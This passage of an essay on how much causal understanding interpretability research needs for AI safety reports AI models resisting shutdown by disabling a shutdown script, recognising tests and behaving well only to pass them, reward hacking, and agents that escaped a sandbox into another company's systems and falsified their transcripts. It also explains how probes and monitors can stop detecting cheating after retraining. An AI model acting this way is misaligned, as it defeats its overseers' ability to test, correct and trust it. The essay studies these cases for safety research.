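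Some researchers see promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain level. Running the addition network on all 1,000 inputs proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is long and doesn't rely on any explanation of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof with a guarantee almost as strong. If part of the explanation is wrong, the proof will usually need extra steps or give a weaker guarantee. So far researchers have done this only for small networks, and they don't know how to get useful guarantees for large ones.

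Simplicity can also mislead us about what a network does, because training rewards low error, and the algorithm that people find simplest may not be the easiest for training to reach. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that some language models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Almost anyone ranking methods of addition by simplicity would have put that one near the bottom. Kantamneni and Tegmark found it by examining the models. Méloux and colleagues make a related point about their tiny networks, where choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate and could exclude a circuit merely for using one more unit.

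### Back to Kirchhoff?

Choosing the simplest account that fits all the results resembles Kirchhoff's demand for a description that is complete and as simple as possible. The formula for hard-to-vary explanations also combines two parts, simplicity and, in place of completeness, accuracy. Kirchhoff warned that people would disagree about which of two descriptions is simpler, and his warning applies here too.

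Kirchhoff made simplicity part of the goal, so he could replace one description with a simpler one without admitting that the first was false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as evidence that an explanation is true, and they apply it only to explanations that already trace the causes inside the network step by step. A researcher who says that a network adds y and z first, and later finds that it adds x and y first, was wrong about the network.

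How much this difference matters depends on which accounts are being compared. All three accounts of the two-unit layer, with their maps included, predict the same output for any values given to the two units, so no experiment on that layer could decide between them. Choosing the simplest is then a choice between descriptions, and Kirchhoff's criterion is the right one to use. An experiment can, however, distinguish the two orders of adding. If the network does compute one of the partial sums, a swap from (4, 5, 9) will produce 12 or 15, depending on which sum it computes, so preferring the simpler algorithm can't replace running the swap.

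## How much causal explanation AI safety work needs

Researchers can determine the order of adding in a small network with a few swaps. The models that companies sell are much harder to analyse, and engineers have to decide whether to release, monitor or retrain them long before anyone knows which algorithms they use. A reliable correlation is enough for some safety work, but other work requires knowing the cause.

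### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

A correlation is enough for prediction as long as new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. The prediction may fail if the tests differ from real use in a way that affects the answers.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct on Anthropic's usual tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, a technique called steering, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8 per cent.

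Zero was the correct figure for the tests, but running more of them would not have improved the forecast for real use, because the model could have recognised those as tests too. The steering experiment did test a cause, but Nanda and colleagues point out that if the direction carried something related to misconduct as well as test awareness, subtracting it might have produced the misconduct instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened. One way to check would be to subtract the same direction during ordinary requests that don't look like tests. If it carries only test awareness, misconduct should hardly change.

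### Detecting unwanted reasoning

A monitor raises an alarm when a running model seems to be doing something wrong. It can rely on a correlation, just as a barometer can warn of storms without causing them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while the model runs. An alarm can use the signal because it accompanies reward hacking, whether or not models know they are cheating, as the title claims they do.

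Probes need very little extra computation, because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. In a companion to the essay by Nanda's team, Google DeepMind researchers suggest using probes as the first of several layers of monitoring. Suppose that 100 of a million actions are harmful, and that a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Most of the flagged actions are harmless, but the probe is still useful because a slower, more resource-intensive check then has to examine only about 10,100 actions instead of a million.

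The correlation can break when a company retrains the model. The toy network with an unused copy shows how:

h₁ = x, h₂ = x, output = 2h₁.

Let x be the strength of the model's tendency to cheat, and suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever h₂ is above 1. The monitor works perfectly at first. But many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step, so only weights that help reduce the error stay large. Nothing in the model uses h₂, so its weight shrinks towards zero and the alarms stop. The model still cheats as much as before, although nobody trained it to evade the monitor.

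A monitor that reads h₁ would be more robust, because the output depends on h₁. It could still fail if the company penalised alarms during training. The network could learn h₁ = 0.1x and output = 20h₁, which keeps the output at 2x but raises no alarm until x is above 10. Engineers can refit a monitor after each round of training, but they need new examples of cheating, identified in some other way.

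### Finding out why an incident happened

People investigating an incident need to know its cause, because different causes call for different responses. Google DeepMind's companion post describes a hypothetical model that puts a security flaw into important monitoring code. The flawed code could look the same whether the model was carrying out a plan against its developers or was confused. The developers should raise the alarm and make major changes in the first case, but a smaller fix may be enough in the second.

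Nanda's team investigated a milder puzzle of this kind with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and used a command to fetch each new one. Its instructions warned that fetching the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished the set. The shutdown script was on the same computer, and the model sometimes disabled it, even when the prompt included the request "please let us shut you down". Someone reading only this record could easily conclude that the model was trying to preserve itself.

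The researchers began with the easiest method, reading the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. This reasoning suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They tested this idea by changing the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence. The model then complied every time, and the researchers stopped there without examining its internals.

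Changing the prompt was an intervention, so this was a causal experiment in the same sense as ablation or patching. It showed that the unclear priority affected the model's resistance to shutdown, and it counts against a strong drive to stay on. It doesn't exclude a weak preference for staying on that a clear order overrides. To test for that, researchers could leave the priority unclear but let the model finish its problems before the shutdown. The two instructions would no longer conflict, so any remaining resistance would need another explanation.

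The result may not apply to other models either. Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models sometimes still resisted after the same clarification. Nanda and colleagues suggest that models trained for programming may treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but could not examine these models to check.

Reading a model's reasoning is less practical when the model writes thousands of words before it acts, but researchers can find the important steps by resampling. Suppose an agent, a model that acts over many steps, writes "the safety check is broken anyway" and later disables the check. Researchers can restart it 100 times from just before that sentence and 100 times from just after it. If it disables the check in 10 of the first set of runs and 70 of the second, the sentence greatly raised the chance of this, whether or not the sentence gave the model's real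 reason.

Sometimes investigators cannot do even this. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the evidence available to two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but METR could not run the main model again. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

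OpenAI stated that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the early activity more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running at the time. By that account, a correlation would have been enough to detect the incident. Explaining the incident is harder, because the transcripts show what the agents wrote and did, but nobody could test what would have changed their behavior.

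### Behaviour as evidence about mechanism

The shutdown case supports Williams and colleagues' view that behavioural and mechanistic research are not opposites. They recommend experiments on unusual cases and patterns of failure, where algorithms that normally give the same answers may behave differently. For instance, a model that adds column by column might make more mistakes when it has to carry repeatedly, as in 4,999 + 1. A model that relies on memorised sums should have more trouble with rare numbers, whether or not the sum requires carrying. A researcher could look for these patterns without examining the model's internals.

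Behavioural evidence can also guide a study of a model's internals. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When the researchers put a sentence before each question saying that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. A model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would have scored zero. A score near 50 per cent could come from guessing or from deliberately answering about half the questions wrongly.

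The researchers then examined the model's internals and found that features for harm and refusal together kept certain attention heads from attending to the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the score alone that the model lost access to the correct option in the step where it normally selects an answer.

The right level of explanation in AI safety work also depends on the purpose. In the shutdown case, identifying the conflict between instructions was enough, because the researchers could change the prompt. Engineers who wanted the model to handle all such conflicts better would need to know more about its training or internals.

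### Repairing a model

Repairing a neural network involves causation in at least one sense, because the change has to be what fixes the problem. Engineers don't always need to know how the change works, just as doctors could prescribe aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. But a change that removes a symptom may leave its source in place, and ordinary tests may not reveal this.

Shone and Dunlap studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models do badly on questions about the subject, but most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low score is enough if nobody will look for another way to get the information, but it is poor evidence of safety if someone can download the model and retrain it. Kutasov's team found a related problem. Training on dilemmas like those in the team's test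 improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

Knowing a cause is especially useful when engineers can't fix the data. Suppose every training example contains some sign that the model is in training. The model could learn to behave well in general or only when it sees that sign, and either would fit the examples equally well. Google DeepMind's companion post describes a method that removes the directions for an unwanted concept from the activations during training, so that the model has to learn without relying on that concept. The post says that enough training pressure can defeat such methods and that better data is often a strong alternative.

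### Google DeepMind gives up completeness

Nanda's team once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, but by December 2025 it was disappointed with its own progress and other people's. Sparse autoencoders still left substantial errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Backup parts made experimental results hard to interpret. Models had also begun to reason at length and use tools, which spreads a computation over many steps and makes some of them random. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. The team's essay takes the milder view that full reverse-engineering might still work and should be one bet among several.

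The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety and looks for a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that resembles the goal. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask another group to discover it. Researchers should try simple methods first, such as prompting and probes, and invent new ones only if those fail.

The essay's main evidence for this approach is the team's work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations with a limited number of entries. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a given amount of error meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from practical tasks, such as classifying harmful requests. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, despite years of work on them, sparse autoencoders did no better than a direction derived from one pair of prompts.

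Kirchhoff aimed for a complete description without causes, and Nanda and colleagues do almost the opposite. They count predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour as a proxy task, which makes causal prediction part of their aim, but they no longer require an account of everything else in the network.

Proxy tasks can mislead too, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a poor test and still miss every model that lies without writing such a statement. Researchers therefore have to keep checking that success on the task still means progress towards the goal.

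### Newton had no ten-year plan

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that people can rarely plan their benefits. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

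Nanda and colleagues anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right. They want some researchers to follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. But they think too many already do, because such work is attractive, so the next researcher to choose a project should usually pick something more practical. They also suggest that people who explore freely should stop after about two weeks to check whether they have found anything testable, then decide deliberately whether to continue. They think the hard part is knowing which ideas are worth pursuing for years.

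Newton's example supports both sides. Halley's question about orbits was specific, and astronomers could check the answer against Kepler's ellipses, so Newton's theory passed something like a proxy task early. But nobody in 1684 could have justified the work by its later use in calculating the masses of distant stars. The team's rule is a good way to expose ideas that don't work, but it gives little help in estimating how valuable a working idea will be.

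### Anthropic turns activations into text

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to monitor misconduct that models don't mention in their reasoning and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

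One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be getting less informative, and a monitor that reads only text will miss whatever a model works out without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

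Anthropic hopes to translate activations into text instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of the code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle come to use words with private meanings. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training, and the team checked its main examples by other methods.

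*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports results from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model sometimes answered in Russian for no apparent reason, and the descriptions helped trace this to badly formed training examples. They also indicated that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. The measured rate of recognition was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The same method gave 4 per cent on conversations from ordinary use, so a result just above 5 per cent is weak evidence by itself. The rates also changed as predicted when the researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic, which is better evidence that the descriptions tracked something real.

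A description can be accurate and useful without giving a cause. Suppose someone who mentions working night shifts on a hospital ward asks for a soup recipe, and the text readout of the model's activations is "the user is probably a nurse". The activations may contain that information, and an auditor concerned about privacy would want to know it. But the model might give everyone the same recipe. Rebuilding the activation perfectly from the text would not show whether the user's job affects the recipe, because the rebuilt activation would contain both the information the model uses and the information it doesn't. To find out, researchers would have to change the part of the activation that represents the user's job and see whether the recipe changes.

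A monitor doesn't need that experiment. If readouts about hiding evidence usually come before a model hides evidence, they are a good reason to raise an alarm, wherever in the network the decision happens. An investigator who wants to claim that a thought caused an action does need the experiment, and should also consider that the describing model may have made up the thought. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving workable and that Anthropic uses such tools in some of its monitors, but warns that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

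### The case for continuing with ambitious work

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that practical tests will displace research aimed at understanding models. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, but researchers compare them with methods that take few and don't use a model's internals. The research that continues is then whatever does best in that comparison, even if it explains little.

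The kinetic theory of gases shows how this could happen. A table of measurements would have predicted the heat needed to warm common gases better than the theory did, but it would not have led anyone to Maxwell's prediction about friction in thin air. Nanda and colleagues would accept making a surprising prediction like that as a proxy task, so the danger the critique describes is greatest when researchers choose tasks on which simple methods already do well.

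Ambitious work is also more attractive if, as Cammarata believes, networks are easier to understand than people feared. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that understanding how models operate is of "overriding importance". Both opinions are reasons to keep some people working on a complete account, though neither shows that one is possible.

The strongest reason is that some safety claims are negative, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goal. In its companion post, Google DeepMind aims to gather evidence about particular acts of misconduct, not to prove that a model is safe. A partial method can find a hidden goal, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists unless the method would probably have found one. Researchers can measure how often the method finds goals they have planted, but a goal that arises by itself might take a different form.

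Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks combine a readable structure with a long tail of messy rules, and are willing to work mainly with the readable part. That is sensible for explaining most behaviour, but a company that wanted to show that its model would never sabotage anyone's work would also need to know what the messy rules could do, or at least put an upper bound on their effects.
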